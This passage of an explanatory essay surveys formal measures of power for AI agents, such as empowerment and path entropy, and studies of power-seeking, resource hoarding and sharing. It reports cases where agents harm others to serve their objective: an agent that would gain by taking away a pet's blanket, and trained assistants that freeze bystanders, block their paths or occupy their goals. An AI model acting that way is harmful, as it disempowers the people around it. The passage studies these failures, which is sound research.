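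His proof uses two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The table compares these positions for an agent that likes three of the outcomes and for one that likes only one. The last two rows give each position's entropy and empowerment.

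| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if three are good | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of a good outcome if one is good | 33% | 50% |
| Entropy of the outcome after the choice | 1.58 bits | 1.79 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position where it can rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers a position where it can favour the one good outcome. Empowerment is higher in the first position and path entropy is higher in the second. The agent's choice adds 2 bits of action entropy in both, so the difference in path entropy comes from the outcomes. By Tarsney's theorem, each measure must be wrong about power for some goals.

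Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any goal. His results are much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky.

### Taking and sharing

An agent that maximizes path entropy can also seek out different places from one that maximizes POWER. Of the two rooms described earlier, the first agent would prefer the one with eight random exits, while the second would prefer the one with four doors to choose from.

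Whether a path-entropy maximizer would hoard resources depends on what the resources do. In the four-room world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, food only kept the agent moving and its energy store was limited, so it had no reason to collect extra food. If resources provide more actions, however, the agent always gains from having more, though by a smaller amount each time. Going from one available action to two adds 0.69 nats per step, while going from ten to eleven adds 0.10.

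These shrinking gains matter when other agents need the same resources. Suppose an agent can divide ten tools between itself and another person. Each tool allows one action, and at every step they both pick one of their own tools at random. If the agent keeps k tools, its score per step is

ln k + β ln(10 − k),

where β is the weight on the unpredictability of everything outside the agent's own choice. With β = 0, the agent keeps all ten tools. With β = 1, it earns 2.20 nats if it keeps nine and 3.22 if it keeps five, so it does best to share equally. In general its ideal share is 10/(1 + β). With several people and β = 1, it would divide the tools equally among everyone, itself included.

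An agent that maximizes only its own empowerment would keep every tool that had a distinct effect. In the closest experiment, the one with the joined pendulums, a much stronger agent tended to restrain the weaker one. But one agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney describes a group ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any one of them could get whatever toppings they suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Conflict becomes likely when people want different things and won't give way.

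### The fence and the pet

The fence experiment of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulates this kind of sharing. An agent with a higher β gave up some of its own choices at the lever so that its pet could roam, which the researchers call altruism. The fence blocks only the pet, so opening it gives the agent no more room to move. But the agent tracks the pet's location, so the pet's movements add to transition entropy. With β = 0, these movements added nothing to the agent's objective, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started.

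The agent's sacrifice is real in terms of its own objective, but it values the pet's unpredictability. The simulated pet has no interests, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would respect them. Suppose the pet has a favourite blanket. At each step it goes to the blanket's square with probability 0.9, and otherwise to one of eight other squares at random. Its next position has an entropy of only 0.53 nats. If the agent threw the blanket away and the pet then wandered among the nine squares at random, the entropy would rise to 2.20 nats. With β = 1, the agent would gain 1.66 nats per step by depriving the pet of its blanket.

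The same problem arises with the ten tools. If the other person always uses the same tool, leaving them any adds nothing to the agent's score, so the agent takes all ten. It would gain more from sharing with someone erratic, or with a machine that rolls dice. Transition entropy also depends on how well the agent can predict others. As its model of people improved, their freedom would add less to its score, so this form of altruism could weaken as the agent became more capable.

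### People's options as the objective

Several researchers have proposed a more direct approach, in which a machine tries to increase what people can do. In 2017 Salge and Polani suggested empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Their robot would protect a person's empowerment, maintain its own, and stay responsive to the person's influence. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues used human empowerment to train assistants that don't need to work out what the user wants. Turner and colleagues cite both as evidence that maximizing human empowerment produces helpful behaviour, along with a game-playing study in which minimizing it produced hostile behaviour.

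This removes the problem with the blanket, because empowerment depends on what the pet could do, regardless of what it usually does. The agent therefore gains nothing by making the pet restless.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues use a simpler measure of the choice available to another agent. They justify it with Turner's theorem that keeping options open is best for most reward functions, so a helper that doesn't know someone's goal can still expect extra choice to be useful. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed for any particular goal. At the fork, a helper that moved every stranger to the right-hand junction would help three quarters of them, if their goals were random, but would put the outcome the others wanted out of reach.

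The harder problem is that empowering one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk toward a goal, which reappears elsewhere when reached. An assistant learns to help only the user, either by raising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal. Yang and colleagues measure empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting state, without maximizing over action distributions. They compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random.

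The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 for each type of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

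The assistant harmed the bystander without being told to. In some layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In others, the assistant used boxes to create a narrow passage and then stood in it.

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues think an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so it freezes the bystander when it can. An assistant that raises the user's empowerment models the bystander's movements as random, which gives it less reason to freeze the bystander. They haven't tested these explanations separately.

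The comparison with a random assistant also affects what counts as harm. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free the bystander by accident, while a trained assistant leaves the box alone because moving it doesn't help the user. The trained assistant therefore counts as disempowering the bystander, even though it has only failed to help. That may be the right conclusion, but if the comparison were with no assistant, the trained assistant would not count as disempowering the bystander.

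One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried an equally weighted sum on 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know which actions each of them can take.

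Maximizing a plain sum can still sacrifice one person for another. If one arrangement gives the user 6 bits and the bystander none, while another gives them 3 and 2.9 bits, the first has the higher sum, 6 against 5.9. If we add the square roots instead, the second scores higher, 3.43 against 2.45. In 2025 Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective of this general kind, a long-term total of human power that gives extra weight to reducing inequality. They also allow for people's limited rationality, because people can't use every option they have in principle.

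Turner and colleagues illustrate that last difficulty with a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, so an ideal chooser could win, but it seems wrong to say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win. They suggest measuring power by the best policies an agent knows about. By that standard, a helper could give someone a thousand more options without making them more powerful, and might help them more by explaining the options they already had.
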